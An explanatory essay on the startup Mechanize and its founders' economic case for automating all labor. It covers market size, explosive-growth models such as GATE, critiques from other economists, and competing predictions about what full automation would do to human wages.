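# Mechanize's economic case for automating all labor: growth, wages and welfare

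## What does Mechanize say the full automation of labor is worth?

Mechanize is a San Francisco software company whose long-term aim is to automate all paid work. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded it in April 2025. They came from Epoch AI, a research institute that Besiroglu had co-founded in 2022 to study trends in artificial intelligence. The move drew angry replies online, some of which Dyos (2025) collected in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. The founders defend the business by arguing that the world spends more on labor than on anything else, so a machine that could supply it would be worth an enormous amount. They say that growth would become far faster than anything on record and that wages would probably collapse, but that most people would still end up much richer.

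Mechanize's current product is narrower. It sells reinforcement learning environments to the leading AI laboratories. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program grades the attempt, and training pushes the model toward whatever earned good grades. The environment is the simulated workplace where this happens, and Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* describes it as including email inboxes, Slack channels, web browsers and coding tools. Mechanize trains no models itself. It began with software engineering, but in *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) described the eventual target as a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that can replace a person in any job done at a computer. They thought grading would be the difficulty. A test suite can check whether code runs, but it can't easily check whether the code will be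 maintainable in two years or suits a customer who never wrote down what they wanted.

Mechanize raised $9.1 million in April 2026 at a valuation of $500 million, according to ifeng's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). In May it released GBA Eval, a test in which a coding agent has 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch. By August, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was in talks with Google over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. Google completed a deal in September. Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), citing Business Insider, reported that Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August and that more than ten engineers had also moved there. Guive Assadi was now chief executive of Mechanize, which would continue its other business. The final price is unclear. It is also unclear whether Barnett and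 Erdil left, because Sina wrote that the company had lost its founding team but named only Besiroglu. In August, Mechanize's website still listed full automation as its long-term goal.

The central figures in Mechanize's argument come from its launch announcement of 17 April 2025, in which Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) called the company's market potential "absurdly large". US workers earn about $18 trillion a year, they wrote, and workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion. Besiroglu used this wage bill as the company's total addressable market, the revenue a business would have if it won every possible customer, as PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for ‘Automation of All Work’* relayed from TechCrunch. The founders added that fully automating labor would probably bring explosive growth, along with goods and services nobody can yet imagine.

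### Some economics

Whether a wage bill is the right measure of that prize depends on how labor contributes to output. Economists usually describe this with a production function, a formula that gives output from the inputs. The most common version is

Y = A · L^a · K^b

where Y is a year's output, L is labor, K is capital (machines, buildings, software) and A is the level of technology. The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input: 1% more labor raises output by about a percent. For the United States a is around 0.6, and 0.4 is a reasonable value for b. Doubling the workforce while leaving capital alone then multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.52, because each worker has half as many machines to work with. Doubling both doubles output exactly. This is what economists mean by constant returns to scale, and it holds whenever the exponents add up to 1. If they add up to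 more, returns are increasing, and doubling the inputs more than doubles output.

The marginal product of labor is the extra output from one more worker, which in this formula is a·Y/L. In a competitive market it equals the wage, because employers keep hiring until the last worker adds only as much as they are paid. Multiplying that wage by the number of workers gives a wage bill of a·Y, so the labor share, the fraction of total income that goes to wages, is a. The launch figure of $18 trillion is consistent with a labor share of 60%, since the US economy is roughly $30 trillion.

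Capital is an accumulable input, which means investment can increase it. Land is a fixed input because investment can't create much more of it. Human labor is close to fixed because populations grow slowly. Full automation, a state in which AI and robots can do every paid task, including newly created ones, would make labor accumulable. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) write in *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress* that AI "scales like capital, yet functions like labor". Investors could then expand labor and capital together and avoid the diminishing returns from expanding only one of them. Fixed inputs would still cause some diminishing returns. If land has an exponent of 0.1 in the production function and labor and capital share the other 0.9, doubling everything except land multiplies output by about 1.87.

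### What the wage bill measures

The $18 trillion wage bill comes to about $109,000 for each of about 165 million US workers. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system able to replace one worker costs $15,000 a year to run. A single seller with no rivals could charge a little under $109,000 and take nearly the whole wage bill. Several sellers would undercut one another until the price fell close to $15,000, which would bring in about $2.5 trillion across all 165 million jobs. The remaining $15.5 trillion would go to buyers, through cheaper goods, and to the owners of whatever else production needs, such as land or patents. The wage bill is therefore the most that AI sellers could collect for today's quantity of labor, and with ordinary competition they would collect far less.

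The $15.5 trillion is also not new wealth, because the economy in this example produces exactly what it did before. It spends $2.5 trillion on chips, electricity and the rest, and income that used to go to workers goes to other people. Society gains the time of 165 million people, which may be worth a great deal but isn't counted as output.

Output can grow further because the workforce need not stop at 165 million. If every human worker stays and nine AI workers are added for each one, with no new capital, the formula gives 10^0.6, or about four times today's output. That is roughly $89 trillion more a year, for about $22 trillion in running costs. The net gain of $67 trillion is more than three times the US wage bill. An additional worker would still bring in about $43,000, well above the $15,000 cost, so investors would have reason to keep adding AI workers, and they would also be buying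 machines and buildings. The wage bill is therefore too low an estimate of what full automation could be worth to society, if the formula holds so far outside the range in which anyone has measured it. That is very uncertain, because the formula assumes that plentiful AI labor can smoothly make up for whatever remains scarce.

The supply of AI labor has started to look less hypothetical. In autumn 2026 Epoch AI estimated that AI prices had fallen thirteenfold in a year, and judged that the computing capacity under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. An agent here is a running copy of an AI system, which is some way from replacing a whole employee.

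Even if the $60 trillion figure for the world's wages is right, it is close to useless as a guide to what Mechanize itself might earn. The company sells training material to the firms that would sell the AI labor, and it has competitors. Fortune (2026) put the global reinforcement learning market at roughly $11.6 billion, about one five-thousandth of the world's wage bill, in an article on Deeptune, a rival that simulates the daily work of accountants and customer support staff. The $500 million valuation and the reported $1.5 billion of the Google talks are also small compared with the wage bill. Besiroglu also said at the launch that the immediate focus was white-collar work, which excludes wages for lifting, driving or nursing until robots can do those things too.

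### Ordinary labor or research?

In the launch text, the founders gave a market size and said they expected most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary tasks rather than from "geniuses in a data center". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, popularized that phrase for AI systems doing research at the highest level. Erdil and Barnett gave their reasons in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*.

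Erdil and Barnett started from the sources of past growth. US labor productivity, or output per hour of work, rose by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Around half of that came from capital deepening, which means more and better equipment per worker. Another 0.8 points came from total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labor and capital cannot explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics credits private research and development with only 0.2 points. Erdil and Barnett added another 0.2 points for public research, bringing the total to about a fifth of productivity growth. They attributed the rest to factors such as better management, learning on the job and the spread of known techniques.

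Labor's exponent is 0.6, and they thought the one for research was probably about a fifth of that. The country also spends about twenty times more on all labor than on research labor. Their rule of thumb was to automate whatever the economy currently pays most for. They also tested a much more generous assumption, that research drives all growth in total factor productivity. Estimates on that basis give research an exponent of about 0.3, half of labor's.

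These numbers support automating research more than the conclusion suggests. An exponent measures how output responds to a percentage change in an input, and the research workforce is small, so the same number of AI workers increases it by a much larger percentage. An AI workforce as large as today's human one would double labor and raise output by about 52% if used everywhere. Used only in research, it would make the research workforce about 21 times larger and, with an exponent of 0.12, raise output by about 44%. An AI workforce a tenth of that size would raise output by 14% if used only in research, compared with 6% if used everywhere. The comparison overstates the gains from research, since laboratories also need equipment and ideas take years to reach factories. Still, it suggests that the case for broad automation gets stronger as AI labor becomes abundant, and that the first AI workers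 might do more good in laboratories.

Erdil and Barnett answered this with an argument about revenue. Most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the firm that paid for it, so firms have less reason to use AI workers for research, however useful the results would be to others. The argument is persuasive as a prediction about where AI companies will find customers, but it does much less to show where the value to society lies.

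AI research is a special case because AI that improves AI could speed up its own progress. Erdil and Barnett doubted that software alone could sustain this for long, because researchers also need experiments, which require computing power and so depend on chips being built. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output. One estimate for labor and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7, and Erdil and Barnett calculated that a similar value in AI research would stop a software-only takeoff before efficiency had improved tenfold. They admitted that nobody had a good estimate for AI research.

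They also thought research jobs were harder to automate than they look. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks a standard occupational survey lists for medical scientists needed nothing beyond abstract reasoning. The others involved handling samples, running equipment or directing studies. By the time AI could do all of that, they argued, it could do most other jobs too. This argument is convincing for medicine but weaker for AI research, where the work happens on computers, salaries are very high, regulation is light, and the firms building the automation know the job firsthand. In October 2026, Epoch AI concluded that AI could not yet automate AI research.

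In the medical essay of August 2025, Barnett and colleagues applied the same argument to the field where people most often hope for AI research, arguing that the main obstacle to longer lives is that the world economy is too small. They wrote that no amount of medical research spending could have produced an MRI scanner in 1925, because a scanner needs liquid helium on an industrial scale for its magnet, sensitive radio electronics for its detector, and cheap computers, which arrived only in the 1970s, to produce the image. Their other example is penicillin, which Alexander Fleming discovered in 1928 but which remained a laboratory curiosity until the 1940s, when wartime engineers adapted methods from making explosives, aviation fuel and rubber to grow it in bulk.

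Both stories show that decades can pass before an industry exists that can use a discovery, but not that industry matters more than discovery. In 1925 nobody had measured the magnetic resonance of atomic nuclei, which MRI scanners depend on, and wartime factories couldn't have made penicillin without Fleming's mold. The founders granted that AI medical research is necessary, so the dispute is about which input is scarcer now, and two historical cases can't settle that.

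### Agents or assistants

All of these figures assume that AI replaces workers. If it mostly helped them instead, production would still need people, and much of the wage bill would still go to them. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) calls the choice between helping and replacing workers a false one and predicts that the market will favor replacement. In its example, a better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with no people at all. In a production function, a tool multiplies what each worker can do without adding workers, while autonomous agents allow investment to increase the supply of labor.

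The founders made this part of a much broader claim, that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it decides. They pointed to inventions that two people made independently, such as the modern process for smelting aluminum in 1886, and to the Aztecs and the Spanish, who separately developed irrigation, street grids and bureaucracy. In their view, societies can give up a technology that has good substitutes, as the United States nearly did with nuclear power, but will still build one that brings quick and overwhelming advantages, like nuclear weapons.

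Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, replied with *Technocalvinism*, an essay whose title compares the founders' position to John Calvin's doctrine of predestination. Drago pointed out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Solar and wind power were uncompetitive for years, until subsidies and determined engineers made them cheap. He also called the founders' position unfalsifiable, because whenever a society has held back a technology, they can say it offered no decisive advantage. These are good objections to the sweeping claim about the order of invention.

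The cleaning example holds despite them because it relies only on firms buying the cheaper option, not on a theory of history. Drago answered that assistive AI could become the cheaper option, or at least stay competitive for a long time. He argued that it is more useful than autonomous agents today and has many more potential customers, so its makers can improve it faster. A model trained on one person's knowledge and designed to serve that person's interests might also do some tasks better than a general-purpose system. But he conceded that these customers lose their buying power once automation takes their jobs, so assistive tools would have to get ahead early, and he offered no guarantee that they would. Solar panels, his own example, spread when they became cheap, which is the mechanism the founders describe. Both sides also have business interests in the debate. Drago's company is building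 the personal models he recommends, and the founders' essay ends with a job advertisement.

Even on the founders' account, people can affect when full automation arrives. Besiroglu told the New York Times in 2025 that they wanted it "as fast as possible". The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'* quoted this line, along with interviewer Kevin Roose's doubts about Mechanize's way of training AI for jobs in which success is hard to measure. The founders reportedly expected full automation to take 10 to 30 years. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years for remote work alone, which excludes physical work. An investor who discounts the future at 7% a year would value a dollar due in 20 years at about 26 cents today.

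## Would automating all labor make the economy grow explosively?

The launch announcement's prediction of explosive growth goes back to the founders' time at Epoch AI. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked whether AI could push world output more than 30% above its previous peak within a year. At the recent average growth rate of about 3% a year, output doubles about every 23 years, while at 30% it would double in under three. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found estimates of AI's addition to annual growth over the next decade ranging from 0.1% to 30%. Most of those forecasts concern AI that does some of the work, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu considered AI that could replace people in nearly all of it. They gave three arguments that such AI could cause explosive growth.

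### More workers, more ideas

Their first argument combines accumulable labor with research. They write output as

Y = A · K^β

where A is again technology, K is the stock of accumulable inputs, AI workers included, and β is its exponent. Technology improves through research, according to

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) · I^λ

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and I is research spending. λ measures how much faster progress becomes when spending rises, and φ measures how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances. The ratio λ/φ gives the long-run payoff: each 1% of growth in research spending goes with λ/φ percent of growth in technology. Erdil and Besiroglu took a value of 0.32 from work on the US economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

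Suppose the economy doubles both its capital, K, and its research spending. With β at 1, the extra capital doubles output, and the research eventually raises it by another 25% (2^0.32 is about 1.25), so output reaches 2.5 times its original level. Investors then have more than twice as much to invest, so the next doubling takes less time and growth keeps accelerating. This happens whenever λ/φ + β exceeds 1. With λ/φ at 0.32, β has to exceed 0.68. If land's exponent is 0.1, as in the earlier example, β is 0.9. Growth would stop accelerating only if fixed inputs had a combined exponent of at least 0.32.

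Erdil and Besiroglu think something similar happened before industrialization, when more people produced more ideas and better technology fed more people. The loop broke when richer societies stopped having more children. AI workers would restore it, because investors can build them. They admit that other theories of growth give more weight to institutions, which investment can't buy in the same way. The condition also determines only the direction of growth, so an economy can satisfy it and still take many decades to reach 30% growth.

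### The price of an AI worker

The second argument needs no new technology at all. Output depends on labor, with an exponent of 0.7, and capital, with 0.3. Investors can buy either, and each AI worker costs c dollars to build. Growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes to AI workers, and it then settles at about

g = 1262 · s · c^(−0.7)

where s is the saving rate, the share of output that the economy invests. Setting g to 0.3 gives the condition for explosive growth:

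c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated c from the roughly $30,000 price of an H100, Nvidia's leading data-center chip in 2023, and a best guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. That put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000. The condition then requires a saving rate of about 20%, which is ordinary for a Western country. A higher estimate of the brain's computation, 10^16 operations a second, raises the cost to $150,000. At that price, the economy would have to invest its entire output to meet the condition, and the formula gives growth of only 6% at a saving rate of 20%.

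The growth formula treats depreciation as negligible, even though the calculation of the chip's cost assumes that it runs for only three years. According to a footnote, depreciation of 30% a year would double the required saving rate from 0.2 to 0.4. Some East Asian countries have saved that much, but 0.4 is far harder to reach than 0.2.

Chips have also become cheaper since 2023. Erdil and Besiroglu cited a trend in which the price of a given amount of computation halves every 2.5 years. If that trend held, the $15,000 worker would cost about $6,000 in late 2026 and the $150,000 one about $60,000. The required saving rates, again without depreciation, would be 11% and 53%, so the lower estimate would now pass easily but the higher one would still fail. Better algorithms may matter more. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP failing to capture AI* (2026) reported that the computing power needed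 for a fixed level of AI falls by about two-thirds a year. But the falling price of what AI can already do gives little idea of what the first complete substitute for a worker would cost.

That substitute would often need a robot body. The paper mentions that industrial robots cost around $100,000 each but leaves them out of c. Adding one to every $15,000 worker would cut growth to about 7% at a 20% saving rate. Many jobs need no robot, and mass production would lower the price, but the effect of leaving robots out is as large as that of the uncertainty about the brain.

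Another difficulty is that AI workers produce things without buying them, so the same number of people would have to find uses for all the extra output. When a country's population doubles along with its output, output per person stays the same. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that most people live far below the standard of the richest, and that closing this gap would take orders of magnitude more output even if no new products were invented. Their answer seems right for the first several doublings of output.

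### A one-time jump

The third argument allows for some tasks that AI can't cheaply do. Output now depends on many tasks that complement one another, and a parameter ρ, which is negative, measures how badly a shortage in one task holds back the rest. It equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If AI makes all but a fraction f of the tasks so cheap that they no longer limit anything, output is multiplied by

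f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

At ρ = −1 the exponent is −2, so leaving a tenth of tasks to people gives a 100-fold increase, and leaving half gives a fourfold increase.

These numbers assume that all the inputs freed by automation move to the remaining tasks. When f is 0.1, each of those tasks receives ten times as much labor and equipment as before. If nothing moved, the gains would be tenfold and twofold. For the larger figures to hold, workers such as accountants would have to become useful nurses and electricians.

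The speed of automation also matters. At 30% a year, a 100-fold increase takes about 18 years and a fourfold increase about five, so automating half of all tasks would count as explosive only if it happened very quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million AI workers. They considered this argument less robust than the other two.

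### The objections

The paper then rates nine objections by the chance that each would block explosive growth. It rates five "unlikely", which means 10% to 33% on its scale: regulation, fixed inputs, slow automation, the difficulty of making AI do what people intend, and faulty statistics. It rates the other four "very unlikely", or 1% to 10%: research may prove harder than expected, people may insist on human-made goods, earlier technologies never caused such an acceleration, and physics sets limits.

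Some of these judgments are generous. On land, Erdil and Besiroglu note that people have built on only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land. If land use grew in step with output, growth of 30% a year would use up the rest, including farms and forests, in 16 years. Land would be used more efficiently as the economy grew, but political resistance would surely start much sooner.

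They take the possibility of slow automation more seriously, because even a 10,000-fold increase in output, spread evenly over 80 years, comes to only 12% growth a year. They doubt that automation could take that long, and they add that the gains wouldn't arrive evenly. Tasks that haven't been automated limit total output, so automating the last few brings the largest gains.

People prefer humans for some tasks even when machines do them better. For example, they still watch human chess champions. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that 5% to 10% of today's tasks are like this. Even if the share is 25% and tasks are strongly complementary (ρ = −2), their formula gives an eightfold increase in output.

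Nine objections that are each unlikely to block explosive growth could still be likely to block it together. If each "unlikely" objection had a 20% chance of blocking it, each "very unlikely" one had a 5% chance, and all nine were independent, the chance that none of them blocked it would be only about 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections aren't independent, because very capable AI would help to solve many of the problems at once. Their final estimate, that explosive growth is "about as likely as not", relies on that judgment.

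They also apply these odds to two different questions. The introduction gives roughly even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen this century. The discussion gives the same odds for explosive growth if the necessary AI arrives. Both can be right only if that AI is very likely to arrive or the odds are approximate, and the category does cover everything from 33% to 66%. The authors warn against high confidence either way because they are applying growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. But they consider a probability of explosive growth below 20% unreasonably low if AI can do most or all tasks.

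### GATE

In March 2025, a month before Mechanize's launch, Epoch AI released a model meant to trace the transition itself. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) lists all three Mechanize founders as core contributors. Erdil started the project and built the prototype, Besiroglu coordinated it, and Barnett worked on the text and the parameter settings.

GATE has three modules. The first turns investment in chips and research into computing power, adjusted for better algorithms. The second uses that computing power to calculate what share of tasks AI can do and how many digital workers there are to do them. The third combines those workers with people and capital to produce output. Some of that output is reinvested in chips and research, so more output pays for more AI, which raises output further. An imaginary planner, who wants to maximize a typical household's lifetime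 welfare, decides how much to reinvest.

Epoch AI's launch post for *GATE* (2025) puts growth during automation at 2 to 20 times the usual 3%. In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Potlogea and Ho reported that growth could exceed 20% once AI could do 30% of tasks, and exceed 30% once it could do somewhere between 50% and 70%. They then changed the model so that investors were uncertain, AI developers captured only part of the benefit of their research, and displaced workers could not move to other tasks. With these changes, growth was still 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and still became explosive near full automation.

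The default run also has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The model's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 50 times the commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data-center project. Potlogea and Ho suspect the world is investing too little, but admit they can't fully explain the gap. Investors may know about obstacles the model leaves out.

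Epoch AI advised readers not to treat the results as precise predictions. GATE leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would make growth faster. It also assumes that software can do physical work without robots and that enough computing power will eventually automate any task, and by default it includes no fixed input. The robustness checks are useful, but GATE isn't independent support for the 2023 paper, because two of the same authors built it around the same mechanism and it assumes full automation is possible.

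### Weak links

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people already have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Someone still has to decide what to compute. Jones calls such remaining tasks weak links, which are the bottlenecks described above.

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) agree with much of Erdil and Besiroglu's case. Their growth model, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, puts the long-run return to research at a third, almost the same as the 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu use. Growth in the model also explodes if machines take over every task, but Jones and Tonetti disagree with Erdil and Besiroglu about how the economy would reach that point.

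Much depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, while GATE's default works out at about 0.6. Erdil and Besiroglu defended higher values with studies that put the elasticity between capital and labor at 0.45 to 0.87. But a firm that gives a worker's task to a machine substitutes capital for labor without making tasks any easier to substitute for one another, so those studies may understate the bottlenecks. Nobody has measured the task elasticity well, though. Jones and Tonetti's own evidence relies on a measurement they call "heroic", in which they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each period.

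Still, they find that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, while their existing machines kept improving, total factor productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023.

In one projection, AI continues the historical pattern, and average income in 2060 is only 13% above its previous trend, with growth reaching 2.5% in 2075. The other projection assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. If 5% of tasks always needed a person, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

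They also consider a scenario close to Mechanize's first target, automating the remote worker. Giving AI unlimited productivity in all cognitive work, about a third of GDP, would raise output by only about 18%. That figure assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If they moved into the remaining jobs, doubling the labor available there, and did the work as well as the people already in those jobs, the same formula would give a rise of about 48%. That would be a large gain but far from explosive growth, unless research or robotics then removed the other bottlenecks.

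*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) responded to an earlier version of the paper, in which output was only 4% higher by 2040. Coey argued that firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits would be. The model does omit this, since its new ideas improve machines across all tasks at once. It also can't represent AI research that speeds up further AI research. Adding digital workers, as Coey proposes, would change less than it seems to, because the model's machines can already replace people task by task. Digital workers would matter only if they could also do the hardest tasks.

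Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects robots to match a typical person at general labor by around 2030, and expects explosive growth of at least 30% by 2040. Its evidence is mostly rapid progress on cognitive tests, which it assumes will carry over to physical work. It also reports that a newer version of Jones and Tonetti's fast projection has growth of 13% by 2040.

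The research organization RAND gives a more moderate estimate. Its simulations compare AI that fully replaces workers with AI that only assists them. Replacement adds 3.8 percentage points to annual growth on average, and RAND treats its results as an upper bound.

### What GDP would record

A technological explosion might not show up as 30% growth in GDP statistics. Real GDP growth is the average growth rate of each good's output, weighted by that good's share of spending. A new product that accounts for 0.1% of spending adds only 0.1 percentage points to growth when its output doubles in a year. By the time people spend heavily on it, they may already have nearly as much as they want. *Exponential GDP growth from linear growth in variety* explains that growth comes mainly from products between these two stages, which already account for a significant share of spending but are still expanding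 quickly.

Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that technology could, in principle, advance many times faster while real GDP growth barely changed. Erdil and Besiroglu had judged it unlikely that statistical errors would hide an explosion, since agencies could correct them. But Trammell's point applies even without errors, because it follows from how the agencies define growth. The 30% threshold is therefore a poor test of how much richer new goods have made people.

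Current data can't settle the question either. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) created the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. But according to Jones, US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers.

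The index could jump while economic growth barely changes, because it measures what AI can do on selected projects, while output depends on what firms use and on the tasks that remain. In Jones and Tonetti's model, even unlimited productivity in software, which is about 2% of GDP, raises output by less than 1%. Slow growth today is therefore weak evidence against explosive growth under full automation. The index is better evidence that remote work may soon be automatable, but even a score of 100% wouldn't cover wiring a house or looking after a dementia patient at night, two of the jobs that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades.

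## What would happen to human wages?

Mechanize's founders have given two different answers. At the launch, Besiroglu told TechCrunch that wages would rise because people would be "more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot perform", as Dyos reported. Six months later, *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicted that wages would collapse under full automation, possibly below subsistence, the lowest wage a person can survive on.

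The two answers describe different situations. While AI does only some tasks, the people who do the rest can become scarcer and more productive. Under full automation, AI can perform every role. Besiroglu's answer therefore describes a stage that Mechanize hopes to move past. Barnett had published the pessimistic answer three months before the launch.

### Why Barnett expects a collapse

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from the same production function as before and the rule that the wage equals the marginal product of labor. Together they give a wage of

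w = a · A · L^(a−1) · K^b

Since a is less than 1, the exponent on labor is negative, so adding workers lowers the wage unless capital or technology grows too. AI workers add to the labor supply, L, and their numbers could grow much faster than the capital they work with. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the US railroad network would take a huge amount of planning and permitting.

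With a at 0.7, the value Erdil and Besiroglu used, ten times as much labor with no extra capital cuts the wage in half. A thousand times as much labor cuts it to about 13% of its original level. The average US worker's pay would fall from $109,000 a year to about $14,000, which would be disastrous but still enough to buy food.

AI workers could also build factories, though, which would add capital, and AI researchers could improve technology. Barnett thinks this might keep wages steady or even raise them for many years. If labor and capital grow by the same proportion under constant returns to scale, the wage doesn't change. The long-run argument therefore depends on fixed inputs. Suppose land is fixed and has an exponent of 0.05, and capital has an exponent of 0.25. When labor and capital both grow a thousandfold, the wage falls to about 71% of its old level (1000^−0.05). Doubling technology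 would then raise it to 142% of that old level.

Barnett replies that technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, the downward pressure on wages from fixed inputs outweighs the gains from new technology, as it did before the Industrial Revolution, when growing populations shared a limited amount of farmland.

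In those days subsistence set a floor under wages. If wages fell below it, people died, labor became scarcer and wages recovered. AI workers need electricity and hardware instead of food. If they cost less to keep running than a person does, investors will keep adding them even at wages too low to feed a human, and the floor will fall to the upkeep cost of AI.

Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. In these estimates, he allowed for customers who prefer people, reluctance to let AI manage things, and laws that protect human workers.

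The odds are hard to derive from the formula, because a limit that might bind in 30,000 years is little guide to wages in 2125. If labor and capital both grew by 30% a year for 80 years, they would increase more than a billionfold. Yet if land's exponent is 0.05, the wage would still be about 35% of today's, even without any new technology.

Food is different because it needs land. In the thousandfold example, rents rise about 700 times while the wage falls to 71%, so a year's pay rents only a thousandth as much land as before. Doubling technology doesn't change that ratio because it raises wages and rents by the same proportion. A worker might be able to afford any amount of software but not enough food. Barnett describes a similar outcome, in which land is used for computers instead of farms until food becomes too expensive for anyone living on a wage. Better ways of growing food on less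 land would counteract this, but the formula can't be used to determine which effect would be larger.

Under full automation, it makes sense to count AI as labor because it would do the jobs in new industries as well as existing ones. Economists count earlier machines that replaced people, such as power looms and automatic telephone exchanges, as capital. Wages rose throughout the industrial age because those machines left plenty of other work, and new industries hired the people they displaced. That history is still a good reason to expect a gradual transition, since some jobs need a license, steady hands or very few mistakes, and many people could move into supervising AI. These factors affect how likely full automation is and when it might come, but they wouldn't keep wages up once it had happened.

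### Comparative advantage

A common reply is that people would always have something to sell, even if AI were better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI worker can write ten reports or clean twenty rooms, while a person can write one report or clean ten rooms. The AI gives up half a report for each room it cleans, but the person gives up only a tenth of one, so economists say the person has a comparative advantage in cleaning. If a clean room trades for half a report, the person can clean for an hour and trade the work for five reports instead of writing one.

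Now suppose an hour of the AI worker's time costs 20 cents. Each report costs two cents and each clean room one cent, so the person earns ten cents an hour. The person is still much better off trading than writing reports alone. But as Barnett points out, the principle only compares trade with no trade. It doesn't guarantee that the wage will buy enough food.

### How much theory can settle

Trammell argues that many people on both sides are too confident about the direction of wages. In nearly all economic models, full automation would greatly raise output and greatly reduce the labor share. Total wages are the product of the two, so they could rise or fall.

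Wages would depend a lot on returns to scale and on whether people still contribute anything that makes machines more productive. Trammell's results below assume that technology doesn't change in a way that favors one kind of machine over another.

| Returns to scale | People still complement machines a little | Machines replace people perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Unclear | Wages fall |
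| Constant | Wages rise | Unclear |
| Increasing | Wages rise | Wages rise |

One of the examples with constant returns is

Y = (√K + √L)²

where K and L already include technology. Machines can produce everything alone here, but they produce a little more with people around. With one unit of each, output is 4 and the wage is 2, so labor gets half of all income. If K rises to 100, output rises to 121 and the wage to 11. Workers now get only 9% of income, but each of them earns five and a half times as much as before.

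If output is instead √(K + L), so that machines replace people perfectly and returns are decreasing, the same increase in K cuts the wage by 86%. Barnett commented on the post that these conditions were almost exactly the ones in his own essay and that he found them fairly plausible. Trammell thinks constant returns are a reasonable approximation for an economy not too different from today's, since natural resources receive only a small share of income.

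Trammell describes another way wages could fall, which doesn't require decreasing returns. In his model, investors can buy either tools for people or machines that work alone. If the machines improve much faster than the tools, investors will stop buying tools, and workers will become less productive. When tools have an exponent of 0.3 in the production function, making the machines ten times more productive cuts the wage to about 37% of its original level. If technology also made workers ten times more productive, the wage would nearly quadruple instead. This seems a more pressing worry than scarce land, because it could happen long before the world ran short of anything, and Mechanize's whole business is to improve machines that work alone.

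### The price of replacing a worker

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives a more optimistic account of average wages. In its model, AI turns computing power into work, and every job takes a certain amount of computing power to replicate. The economy eventually automates all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy or delivering goods, but it may leave some other work, perhaps crafts or hospitality, to people.

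A person who does a job frees up the computing power that would otherwise do it. The person's wage is the value of what that computing power can produce elsewhere. Wages in the jobs left to people must be lower than that value, because otherwise automating them would be profitable. Labor's share of income still goes to zero, because computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't.

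This is close to Barnett's idea of a wage floor, but it can lead to very different wages. Under constant returns, each additional unit of computing power produces as much as the last, so computing power stays valuable however abundant it becomes. If land or materials run short, extra computing power adds less and less, and its value falls toward what it costs to supply. Wages therefore depend more on how much the next AI worker would add to output than on how cheap AI becomes to run.

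Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't lose. If 1% of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before, then with constant returns they would produce 1% of what the whole workforce used to produce. In an efficient economy this move can't raise output, so those workers must already be adding at least that much where they are. Total wages must then be at least as high as before AI.

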